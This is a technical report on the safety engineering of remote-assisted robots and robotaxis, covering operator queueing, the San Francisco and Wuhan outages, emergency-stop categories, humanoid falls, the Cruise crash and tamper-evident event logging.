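The average number of operators busy at once is A = N × r × h, where N is the number of vehicles, r is the number of requests each vehicle sends per hour, and h is the time in hours an operator spends on each request. If 1,000 vehicles each send a request every two hours and each request takes one minute to answer, A = 1,000 × 0.5 × 1/60, or about 8.3, so roughly eight operators would be busy without a break. If every vehicle sends a request every five minutes, A rises to 200.

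These numbers leave no reserve. Requests arrive irregularly, so some have to wait even when there are enough operators on average. The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang developed a formula for this in the early twentieth century to plan telephone exchanges. With c operators, the probability that a request has to wait is

C = X / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)! + X), where X = (Aᶜ/c!) × c/(c−A)

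and the average wait is C × h / (c − A). For the fleet that sends a request every two hours, this gives:

| Operators | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Nearly all | Keeps growing |
| 9 | 76% | 68 seconds |
| 10 | 49% | 18 seconds |
| 12 | 18% | 3 seconds |

Adding three operators cuts the wait from over a minute to three seconds, so a company can offer fast answers at a modest cost if requests for help are independent. In a citywide emergency they are not, because the same event makes every car need help at once, as in a common-cause failure.

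Suppose the fleet of 1,000 cars has 12 operators when every car suddenly needs help every five minutes. The cars would send 200 requests a minute, but the operators can answer only 12, so each car would get an answer about once every 83 minutes. If a car drives for four minutes after each answer and then stands still until the next one, only 48 cars would be moving at any moment. This estimate assumes that no car can resolve its question alone. To prevent such a backlog, the company would need about 17 times its normal staff, and it could hardly bring them in within minutes.

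Reducing the number of requests is more practical. Zoox monitors how busy its operators are and can take taxis out of service, call in more staff or transfer work to another centre. An operator might also answer one question for a whole district, for example by confirming that its traffic lights are out. Requests from cars blocking a junction should be answered first.

### The San Francisco blackout

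On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. It affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Fortune (2025). Videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the software sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day during a power outage and sent many requests at once. The backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, directed the cars to park and brought them back to its depots in waves.

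Waymo's cars crossed an impressive number of dark signals, but the company did not say how many cars stopped or how long they waited, so nobody can calculate a failure rate. The company's explanation is plausible and fits the queue calculation. It also means the cars could probably have crossed many of the junctions where they waited. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment and had not yet adapted them to its larger fleet.

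The company's main remedy was to send the cars information about power cuts so that they would need fewer confirmations. This reduces the agents' workload but removes a check when junctions are chaotic. The company also promised better emergency plans and further training for the fire, police and ambulance services.

Some robotaxis were also blocking others, according to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if remote staff handle each car separately. Answering requests in order of arrival could make the jam worse, since the first car to request help may have nowhere to go.

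### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, many driverless taxis belonging to Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Press accounts suggest that the cars lost their connection to their operators, but the authorities have not confirmed this. In San Francisco, the cars could still reach their operators, but too slowly.

| Question | Police statement | Other accounts |
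|---|---|---|
| When did it start? | Calls began at 8:57 p.m. | – |
| How many cars stopped? | "Multiple" | Between 80 and "at least 100" |
| What was the cause? | A system failure, as a preliminary finding | A lost connection to Baidu's cloud servers |
| Who was harmed? | No injuries; everybody left the cars safely | Several rear-end collisions; some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours |

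Zhang (2026) reports the police statement in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*, and Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) gives the same time and preliminary cause. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* attributes the higher number of cars to a traffic police officer in a video, so that number was not part of the formal statement. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang mentions videos of other vehicles hitting the stopped taxis from behind.

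According to the most specific account of the cause, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, the cars lost contact with the cloud platform and then followed their minimal-risk strategy, which was to stop where they were. Passengers' accounts partly fit this, since customer service told them there was a network problem, but a customer-service explanation during an emergency is weak evidence. Baidu had not published the cause or its corrections by early September, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Wuhan's transport authority had promised in April to publish the investigation's findings.

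In HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, a passenger named Lu describes being stuck on an elevated road between fast-moving lorries, with an SOS button that did not connect him to anyone. After nearly two hours, the car drove itself to the shoulder. Its motors and steering evidently worked by then, though someone may have restored the connection or sent it a command. If the car could have pulled over at the start without outside help, Lu would have spent those two hours in a much safer place.

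Another passenger reached customer service within about ten seconds and got permission to leave the car, while a third had to call more than 20 times, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). This suggests that the call centre was overloaded and had too few people answering calls, not that every phone connection had failed.

Sending staff to the cars creates a similar queue. One car's screen said help would arrive in about five minutes, which may be realistic for a single breakdown. If 100 cars stop at once and ten crews need 20 minutes for each, including the journey, the last passenger waits 200 minutes. A company can plan for more crews, but cars that park themselves without a connection reduce the danger for everyone still waiting.

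Baidu suspended the Wuhan service the next day, and China later froze new robotaxi licences, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). By early August, customers could again order cars in three Wuhan districts.

### The warehouse robot at night

If each of the warehouse's ten robots sends a one-minute request every two hours, a remote supervisor is busy for only five minutes an hour. Paying someone to wait for the other 55 would be expensive, and Bainbridge's work on automation suggests that the person's attention would drift. One team could instead serve 100 such sites, with the same workload as the fleet of 1,000 cars. But a faulty software update at all the sites would then produce the same backlog as the San Francisco blackout.

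The operators' working hours matter too. May Mobility gives its staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks. The companies published no error rates by hour of shift, so it isn't possible to tell how much these schedules affect the operators' answers.

The robot also has to detect that the connection has failed. A common method is a heartbeat, a short message that the operator's computer sends at regular intervals. With one message every 100 ms, the robot could treat three missing messages as a lost connection. At the remote driving speed of 0.56 m/s, it would travel about 17 centimetres before detecting the loss, and would then brake. If the operator was only giving advice, the robot could finish carrying its crate and park, as long as the rest of the job needed no confirmation.

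A half-working connection is more dangerous than a lost one. If the video freezes while the joystick still works, the operator may steer by an old image of an empty aisle that is no longer empty. Each command should include the time of the image the operator was looking at, so the robot can reject commands based on images that are too old. May Mobility's system similarly blocks expired commands.

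Finally, each question needs a default action in case nobody answers. If the robot can't identify a crate, it can leave it on the shelf and continue with the next job. If a fallen pallet blocks the aisle, it can take another route or park away from fire exits. The designers should choose these defaults before deployment and test them by disconnecting the network during a job.

### Rules for remote help

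China has gone furthest in requiring cars to cope without remote help. Its mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, applies to passenger and goods vehicles from 1 July 2027 (Internet Info Agency, *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2026). TechNode reports that the standard replaces a recommended one from 2024 and covers remote assistance. Manufacturers must build complete safety systems before they put such cars on the road (Cheng, *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

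The draft standard that its developers submitted for approval in June 2026 addresses the kind of failure reported in Wuhan. According to 凤凰网科技's article on the outage, the car's own system must choose a reasonable response when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and may not leave the problem to remote staff. What counts as reasonable should depend on the road. A regulator could accept stopping in the lane on an empty side street, but should not accept it on an elevated road full of lorries.

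China is also setting standards for the systems that vehicles connect to. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* lists five recommended standards, published in November 2026, for roadside data and computing, cybersecurity platforms and the security certificates that vehicles use to communicate. Such standards can make connections more reliable and harder to attack, but a car still needs a plan for when its connection fails.

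According to AUTOCRYPT's summary, the global rules that a UN forum approved in June 2026 require a system that relies on a person to verify that the person is ready before handing over control. For a remote driver, a sensible check would also have to cover the connection, because even an alert operator isn't ready to take control if the video image is frozen.

The United States has no federal standards for remote operations and no limit on the delay between car and operator, according to the office of Senator Edward J. Markey. However, Zoox follows California's training rules, and the federal exemption it operates under expressly permits remote guidance and sets conditions for training and reporting. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' use of remote staff and announced that he was working on legislation, according to a statement from his office.

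Industry groups have filled part of the gap with voluntary guidance. A best practice for remote assistance dates from 2023, and the auditor TÜV SÜD examined Waymo's programme against it in 2025. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) added guidance in August on training and assessing remote staff. Neither document gives the public a figure for how often staff intervene or how often they are wrong.

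Much of the political debate has been about where the operators work. In February 2026 Florida was the only state that required them to be in the United States, according to a letter from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Waymo's figures suggest that such a rule would shorten the delay by about a tenth of a second in each direction. The rule would not have prevented the mistake at the school bus, because that agent was working in Michigan.

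## Emergency stops and safe states

Designers of a warehouse robot must decide in advance what its motors, brakes and arm will do when someone presses the emergency stop. Cutting the power is usually right for a conveyor belt, but a robot balancing on two legs would fall over.

### Three ways to stop

IEC's *Safety of machinery*, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines that engineers call IEC 60204-1, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power:

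- Category 0: the power to the motors goes off at once.
- Category 1: the motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, and then the power goes off.
- Category 2: the motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, and the power stays on.

Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* gives the same definitions from the US standard, NFPA 79, and describes category 0 as an uncontrolled stop. "Uncontrolled" means only that the motors no longer control the movement. Brakes can still act, and on many machines springs apply them as soon as the power fails.

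An emergency stop may use category 0 or 1. According to *Stop Categories*, the standards explicitly rule out category 2, because a motor that still has power can move. The supplier Motor Control Warehouse understates this when it says that category 2 is not usually considered suitable. Category 2 is useful for protective stops. When the warehouse robot's scanner detects a passer-by, the arm can hold its crate under power and carry on a few seconds later. While the arm is stopped, the motor drives should check that it stays still and cut the power if anything moves.

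Once the power is off, a raised arm needs brakes to hold it up, and a magnetic gripper releases its load.

### From the button to the motor

ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, requires a button at each operator's station and wherever else the risk assessment shows a need for one. People must be able to reach it without putting themselves in danger, and a hand-operated button should be 0.6 to 1.7 metres above the floor. A mobile robot carries its buttons on board because the hazard moves with it. The warehouse robot needs one on each side, so that a worker trapped by the arm on the left doesn't have to reach around to the right. Along a conveyor, a pull-cord serves the same purpose, and the IEC (2026) device standard covers both cords and buttons.

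The second edition of ISO 13850 (ISO, 2006) made mechanical latching and manual reset compulsory. A latching button stays down until someone deliberately releases it. Motor Control Warehouse explains that the button must latch whenever its contact opens, however slowly someone presses it. Otherwise a half-pressed button could stop the machine and then let it start again. The button also must not latch without opening the contact, because it would look pressed while the machine kept running.

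Releasing the emergency stop button must not start the machine. It only permits a restart, as a diagram in the first edition of the standard showed (ISO, 1996). Starting the machine takes a separate command, because the person who releases the button may not see a technician on the far side with a hand in the robot arm.

On the warehouse robot, a category 1 emergency stop could work like this:

1. Pressing the button opens two contacts. Current normally flows through both, so a broken wire has the same effect as a pressed button.
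2. The safety controller detects the open circuit, orders the wheel drives to brake and starts a timer.
3. When the wheels stand still or the timer runs out, the controller withdraws the signal that allows the drives to produce torque. Engineers call this function safe torque off.
4. Springs apply the parking brakes and the brakes in the arm's joints.

Safe torque off works inside the motor drive. A typical robot motor turns because the drive switches six transistors on and off in sequence, which creates a rotating magnetic field. When safe torque off removes the enabling signal, the switching pulses no longer reach the transistors and the field collapses. The motor then cannot follow movement commands even if the main computer keeps sending them, which matters because an emergency stop must work regardless of what the model steering the machine does.

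The timer in the second step is there in case the controlled braking fails. Safe torque off doesn't hold up a load, and it leaves the drive connected to the battery, so a technician still has to switch off and lock the main power before touching the wiring.

Robots with many joints often send the stop signal over a data network instead of over separate wires. Agility Robotics, the maker of the humanoid Digit, uses a safety protocol that carries emergency stop signals and sensor feedback inside the robot. Such protocols add a checksum and a counter or session number to each message, and the receiving part stops if no valid message arrives in time.

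### Stopping when a signal ends

The three-position switch on the packer's hand-held control is an enabling switch, which stops the robot without anyone having to find a button. If the packer squeezes the switch in fright, relaxing the hand to the middle position must not restart the robot. The packer has to let go completely first. The control also needs a separate emergency stop.

ISO 10218 limits an industrial robot's arm to 250 millimetres per second when a person guides it at reduced speed. If the site applied the same limit to the wheels, the robot would travel about 7 centimetres after the packer let go before stopping, assuming a braking delay of 0.2 seconds.

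Wireless emergency stops use a heartbeat, like the link to a remote operator. The robot stops if it doesn't receive this regular signal within a set time, so it stops if the unit's battery dies, the unit is dropped, or the person carrying it walks out of range. Pressing the button can also send an explicit stop command, which works faster than waiting for the timeout.

Designers have to choose how many missing messages count as a lost link. Suppose the unit sends ten messages a second and the radio loses 1% of them at random. A robot that stops after three missing messages in a row would make a false stop about once every 28 hours. A site with ten robots, each running 4,000 hours a year, would have about 1,400 false stops a year. If the robots waited for five missing messages, the site would have one false stop in about seven years, but each robot would travel 0.3 metres further at full speed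 before reacting to a real loss. This calculation is optimistic because real losses come in bursts, for example when a robot passes behind steel shelving. The site has to measure its radio coverage before it settles on a number.

Unlike a fixed emergency stop button, a wireless one may be switched off or paired with another robot, so someone could press it in an emergency to no effect. ISO 13850 therefore requires measures to prevent people from confusing active and inactive buttons, such as making a button red only while it works.

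### Stopping distance and separation distance

The stopping distance is v × t + v²/(2a), where v is the speed, t is the delay before the stop takes effect, and a is the deceleration, which depends on the stop category. The table shows the warehouse robot at 1.5 m/s with a delay of 0.2 seconds. The decelerations are illustrative.

| Type of stop | Deceleration | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Category 0 without brakes: the robot coasts | 0.2 m/s² | 5.9 m |
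| Category 0 with spring brakes | 3 m/s² | 0.7 m |
| Category 1: the motors brake | 1.5 m/s² | 1.05 m |

Cutting a robot's power immediately can give the longest or the shortest stopping distance, depending on the brakes. The shortest distance isn't always the best, because a crate on a smooth platform may slide off when the robot brakes at 3 m/s². Stopping distance also depends on the load, so ISO 10218 requires manufacturers to state an industrial robot's stopping times and distances for different loads, speeds and arm positions.

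These distances are sufficient for someone who is standing still. If the person is walking towards the robot, the gap shrinks from both sides. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, written for industrial robots that share a space with people, gives a separation distance at which the robot has to start its stop:

S = vₕ × (t + v/a) + v × t + v²/(2a) + C + Z

The first term is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes. vₕ is the person's speed, normally taken as 1.6 m/s. The next two terms are the robot's stopping distance. C allows for a part of the body that gets closer before the sensor detects it, and Z for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot. With 0.2 metres for C and Z together, the warehouse robot needs the following distances:

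| Robot's speed | Person's approach | Robot's stopping distance | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 1.92 m | 1.05 m | 3.17 m |
| 0.75 m/s | 1.12 m | 0.34 m | 1.66 m |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.09 m | 0.93 m |

Slowing from 1.5 to 0.3 m/s cuts the stopping distance by 91% but the separation distance by only 71%, because the person keeps walking at the same speed. A robot that always kept this separation distance could rarely travel at full speed in a busy aisle. ISO 3691-4 is less strict and requires a driverless truck only to stop before reaching a stationary person. The site's operator has to decide whether workers look where they are going often enough to justify the shorter distance.

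The allowance of 0.2 metres may also be too small. A scanner near the floor detects legs, and a worker who leans forward can have a hand far ahead of their legs. For fixed machines, ISO 13855 adds up to 1.2 metres to account for this. Adding 1.2 metres here would bring the distance at full speed to more than four metres.

### When stopping does the harm

European law requires an emergency stop on most machines but makes an exception where a stop would not reduce the risk. Stopping immediately can increase the risk for several kinds of machine.

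| Machine | Effect of an immediate stop | Safer response | What has to keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot | It falls, perhaps onto someone | Crouch or sit, then cut the power | Leg motors and balance control |
| Drone | It drops | Hover or land; open a parachute if the motors have failed | Enough motors to stay up, or the parachute |
| Driverless car | It blocks a lane | Pull over, if the way is clear | Steering, brakes and sensors |
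| Surgical robot | The tool stays in the tissue | Hold still while staff free the tool by hand | Joint brakes and a manual release |

A drone that loses its motors at 20 metres hits the ground two seconds later at about 70 km/h. Cutting the motors over an empty field may still be better than letting a faulty drone fly on towards a crowd. A surgical robot is hard to stop safely because an arm that goes limp could drag the tool through tissue, and one that locks in place cannot follow a patient who moves.

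*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore proposes letting the task determine how a system moves to its least risky condition. But every response in the table except the parachute and the manual release needs motors or sensors, which may have failed. A good design attempts the controlled response for a limited time, then cuts the power whether or not the response has worked.

The warehouse robot needs different responses to different triggers. If the network fails while the arm is holding a crate two metres up, the robot can take four seconds to lower it. If someone presses the emergency stop because the arm is squeezing a colleague against a shelf, four more seconds of movement would be dangerous, so the arm has to stop where it is. The joint brakes would then keep the colleague pinned. ISO 10218 therefore requires a way to move an industrial robot's arm without drive power,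 for example by releasing the brakes one joint at a time. Workers on every shift need to know where that release is and how heavy the arm will be when it comes loose.

### Humanoids that sit down

A humanoid's weight is itself a hazard. Agility's newest model, Digit 5, weighs 129 kg and is 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. A fall that lowers its centre of mass by 0.8 metres releases about 1,000 joules, six times the kinetic energy of the warehouse robot at full speed. Humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal, in a report republished by Mint, that they knew of no one killed or seriously hurt by a humanoid. But few humanoids work close to people yet.

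Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* recounts that the third generation of the company's Digit robot at first had only a remote emergency stop. The engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but when communication with it failed, the robot fell over. The next design put a safety controller on board and gave Digit a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Agility didn't consider this enough to protect people beside the robot, so the Digits it has deployed work behind barriers.

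According to Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, Digit 5 avoids people and stops or sits down when they come near, and an independent safety controller triggers this response. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

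Crouching is a sensible response because a robot that is already low has little height left to fall from, but it takes time. If Digit 5 needs 0.2 seconds to react and one second to crouch, a person walking towards it covers 1.9 metres before it is down. If it can hit anyone within 1.8 metres when it topples, it would have to start responding when the person is about 3.7 metres away. At a blind corner, the person may first appear at half that distance. The response also depends on AI to detect people, so the safety controller does not protect anyone the AI misses.

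Neura Robotics, a German company, has planned for faults that rule out a controlled crouch. Its founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal that after a fault such as an unresponsive knee, the 80 kg humanoid 4NE1 first tries to regain its balance. If that fails, it collapses straight down like an imploding building. This should endanger a much smaller area than toppling over, but Reger was describing the design, not reporting test results. It is also unclear how well the collapse would work if the robot were leaning forward with a heavy box.

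Other makers avoid the problem by using wheels instead of legs. Dexmate puts the battery and electronics of its robots in a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low. Such a robot can't climb stairs, but on a flat warehouse floor that matters much less than being able to cut the power at any time.

### The robot that would not lie still

In August 2026 a humanoid robot at the World Robot Conference in Beijing fell on its back during a demonstration and thrashed its arms and legs. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) reports that its remote-control link had apparently failed and that several engineers struggled to switch it off. According to a column in Mint, they had to pin it down first.

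The cause is not public. One plausible explanation is that the balance software kept running after the fall and tried to correct a posture it could no longer correct. The loss of the link evidently did not lead to a safe state. Cutting the power would have been safe once the robot was on its back, because it could not fall any further, but might have been dangerous a few seconds earlier. The right way to stop a humanoid therefore depends on its posture, and a lost link must trigger a different response when the robot is standing than when it is lying down. As the engineers' struggle showed, nobody can safely press a button on the robot's body while its limbs are flailing, so such a robot also needs a second stop that works from a distance.

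No international standard yet covers these questions. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is a committee draft on which consultation has begun. It applies to robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include four-legged robots and wheeled balancing robots. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a company taking part in the work, says that development began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule. The draft still needs an ISO-wide vote and final approval, and the expert panel expects to publish the standard by mid-2028.

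Agility plans to make Digit 5 generally available by the end of 2027, so the first buyers will have to judge the safety of its crouch without a finished standard. The draft standard covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator alone controls. It probably would not cover a remote-controlled robot at a trade fair, for both reasons.

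### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. Cruise (2024) published an investigation it had commissioned, including a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the investigation's timelines into a single sequence.

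| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A Nissan with a human driver hits the woman in the next lane at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres from the point where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The car begins to brake and steer, at 31 km/h |
| 0 | The car hits her at 30 km/h and then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop with the woman underneath |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
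| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | The software registers the mismatch between the wheels and begins a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 6 metres, at up to 12 km/h |

Exponent and Koopman disagree about the first impact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. Koopman stresses that the car could have avoided it by braking the moment the woman landed in its lane, and that it had been tracking her while she stood in the Nissan's path. They agree that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

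According to Exponent, the car moved again because its software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision. The car was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision, but would have stayed where it was if the software had classified the crash correctly. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car also failed to detect that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

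A better pedestrian detector might not have prevented the dragging. The car recognised the woman only intermittently, but Exponent found that this did not contribute to the response after the collision, because the software treated every object other than a vehicle like a pedestrian. The software tracked her position inaccurately because she was too close to the car for its laser sensors to detect her properly. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

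Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over, so they could not help in time. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without the remote staff's approval, because it had recent evidence that someone had been struck and then lost from view. He also points out that the "minimal risk condition" in J3016 is only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and despite its name need not be the least risky option. Cruise's car had made such a stop before it moved again to find a better one.

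The rules for emergency stops on factory machines would have prevented the Cruise car from moving again on its own. Under those rules, a stop stays in force until a person resets it, and the machine moves only after a separate command. The Cruise car's first stop lasted a twentieth of a second, and the same software that had misjudged the collision was able to end it.

The argument for pulling over is that a car stopped in its lane may be hit from behind, as happened to some in Wuhan. On a motorway that danger could outweigh the others. On a city street with a 40 km/h limit, after a collision whose cause the car cannot determine, moving a few metres towards the kerb does not seem worth the risk of driving over a person. The car could wait in its lane with its hazard lights on until someone has looked underneath, and pull over by itself only if its sensors show that the space around and below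 it is clear.

The warehouse robot can follow a stricter rule because stopping doesn't put it at risk of being hit from behind at 100 km/h. If the wheels meet unexpected resistance or the arm touches something it can't identify, the robot stops, applies its brakes and waits for a worker to check it. It should not back away by itself, since reversing can drag a trapped person as easily as driving forwards. If each of the ten robots bumps into a pallet once a week and every check takes five minutes, the site loses 50 minutes of work a week.

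## Logging what the machine and the person did

When the warehouse robot stops after an unexpected contact, two workers may disagree about whether it turned before or after somebody shouted. A log can settle the question if the designers set it up to record the relevant events.

### What a log must contain

An investigator has to be able to follow the event through the whole control loop. The log therefore needs:

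- sensor data, including camera images and scanner distances;
- the software's reading of the scene: which objects it detected, where, and with what confidence;
- the command the model proposed and the command that reached the motors;
- changes of mode, and who or what had control;
- requests to people, what those people saw on the screen, and what they answered;
- stops and their triggers;
- faults;
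- the versions of the model, the software, the map and the safety settings.

A log that records only that the robot braked doesn't show whether the model detected a worker and slowed down or commanded the robot to keep driving until the safety controller intervened. The second case is a near miss, and the site can find it only if it logs both the model's command and the safety controller's. The log should also include faults that don't stop the robot by themselves. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists sensor drift, outdated position estimates and communication delays among the conditions that can turn an acceptable command into an unsafe movement.

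The devices that record log entries also need synchronised clocks. An ordinary quartz clock can gain or lose about 1.7 seconds a day, so after a day without synchronisation, the clocks in a robot and a worker's hand-held control could be more than three seconds apart. Investigators could not then tell whether the worker pressed the stop button before or after the robot's arm moved. Networked devices can avoid this by regularly exchanging time signals.

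### Buffers and triggers

Most vehicle recorders use a rolling buffer, a fixed amount of memory in which new data overwrites the oldest. When a trigger occurs, the recorder continues for a few seconds, then copies the buffer to permanent storage and locks the copy. The buffer has to be long enough to include the cause of the event. In December 2024, US regulators decided to extend the recording period before a crash from five seconds to 20, because five seconds often missed the driver's actions that led to the crash.

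The trigger determines which events leave a detailed record. Traditional recorders save data when an airbag deploys or the vehicle slows very abruptly, according to *A Model for the Design of Automated Vehicle Event Data Recorders*. The paper finds that current standards lack detailed design requirements for automated vehicles. Under UN Regulation 160, which covers event data recorders in cars and vans, one trigger is a change in speed of more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. A two-tonne car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 30 km/h loses only about 1 km/h, so the collision would not set off this trigger. The regulation has another trigger for pedestrian protection devices, such as pop-up bonnets, but not every car has one of these devices. The warehouse robot's top speed is 5.4 km/h, so even driving into a wall would not reach the 8 km/h threshold.

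More sensitive triggers fill the memory with harmless events. *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), by the vehicle manufacturers' and suppliers' associations OICA and CLEPA, argues that sudden braking is too sensitive a trigger for lorries that have to store data for several months. The associations' members would pay for the extra storage, but the problem is real. TRL, a British transport research organisation, describes the opposite difficulty of defining a data set that also covers near misses and emergency manoeuvres.

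For the warehouse robot, sensible triggers are an emergency stop, unexpected force on the arm, and any time the safety controller overrides the model. A "mark" button would let workers save the last 20 seconds after a near miss that no sensor registered. An ordinary protective stop for a passer-by needs only one log line with the time and cause.

### Keeping the data intact

Aircraft recorders have to survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C, while car recorders only have to survive standard crash tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving*, a UN working group had not settled the question of fire survival for car recorders by February 2026, and in November the Netherlands proposed further work on it. Fire could also destroy the recorder in a robot with a large battery.

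Sending a copy to a server protects the data from fire and impact, but not from a lost connection. If the cars that stopped in Wuhan had lost contact with the cloud, they could not have uploaded anything during the outage. The recorder therefore needs its own memory that keeps data without power, and a small backup power supply to finish writing when the main battery fails.

Someone may also alter the log afterwards. A hash chain makes this detectable. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change in the data produces a completely different fingerprint. Each log entry eₙ gets a fingerprint that also depends on the one before it:

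hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means the two pieces of data are joined. If somebody changes entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. But a person with full control of the recorder could recalculate the whole chain or delete the last entries. The robot should therefore send its latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as an insurer, once a minute. Then, as long as the connection was working, nobody could change more than the last minute of the log without detection.

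The chain proves only that an entry has not changed since the recorder wrote it. If a badly calibrated scanner reported an occupied aisle as empty, the chain preserves that error. Access to the recorder matters too, and a standard from the engineering association IEEE (2023) includes a lock for the vehicle's diagnostic port.

### Storage for the warehouse robot

The estimate below assumes two cameras, each producing 4 megabits of compressed video a second, and a scanner that measures 1,000 points 25 times a second.

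| Data | Kilobytes per second | Gigabytes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Two cameras | 1,000 | 3.60 |
| Laser scanner | 100 | 0.36 |
| Joints, wheels and forces | 20 | 0.07 |
| Detected objects and commands | 12 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1,132 | 4.08 |

At 4,000 operating hours a year, one robot would produce about 16 terabytes of data a year and the ten robots 163 terabytes. Video accounts for 88% of this, so the site can save most of the storage by handling video differently from the other data. A week of complete data takes up about 314 gigabytes per robot, which fits on an ordinary drive. The last two kinds of data in the table take up only 461 gigabytes a year.

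Compression discards details that may have influenced the model. Uncompressed images from both cameras, at 1,280 by 720 pixels and 15 frames a second each, would take up 83 megabytes a second. That is too much to keep all day, but 30 seconds takes only 2.5 gigabytes, so the robot can hold these images in its rolling buffer and save them only after a trigger.

A confirmed command needs little space. The entry below is for a lift over an aisle where someone is working.

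| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry and time | 48,211; 14 May, 14:03:10.020 |
| State | Robot 6, automatic mode, standing at shelf 14, gripper empty |
| Scene | One person in aisle 3, 2.1 m away, confidence 0.94; scanner agrees |
| Proposed command | Lift a 12 kg crate over the aisle to 1.80 m at 0.35 m/s |
| Request | Sent at 14:03:07.410 to worker 17, with the crate outlined on the image |
| Answer | Approved at 14:03:09.860, valid for 5 seconds |
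| Command to the motors | Same lift at 0.20 m/s; safety controller reduced the speed |
| Versions | Model 4.2.1, safety settings 17, map of 12 May |
| Previous fingerprint | 9f3c…a17e |

The worker took 2.45 seconds to answer, which is long enough to look down the aisle. If most of a worker's approvals came within half a second, the site would have reason to suspect habituation. The result of the lift belongs in a separate entry, so that a power failure during the lift does not erase the approval.

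### What the rules require

No single law covers all the machines in this field. The table compares five sets of rules.

| Rule | Content | Trigger | Retention | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorders (UN Regulation 160) | Speed, braking, seat belts and crash forces | Abrupt change in speed, airbag or pedestrian protection device | Until a later event overwrites it; locked after an airbag deployment | All new cars in the EU since July 2024 |
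| UN data storage system for automated driving (Regulation 157) | Activation, takeover requests, driver override, emergency manoeuvres, failures | Each such occurrence | 2,500 entries, which the regulation equates with six months of use | In force for Level 3 lane-keeping systems |
| China's GB 44497-2024 | Motion, commands, detected objects, images, driver's readiness | Crash or request for hard braking; continuous in lorries and buses | Draft: five events and 2,500 time-stamped entries; eight hours if continuous | Since 1 January 2026 |
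| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Interventions and safety software versions; safety-related decisions of self-evolving systems | Each intervention or upload; decisions during operation | Five years; one year for decisions | From 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Events that help to identify risks and monitor a high-risk system | Automatic during operation | At least six months | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

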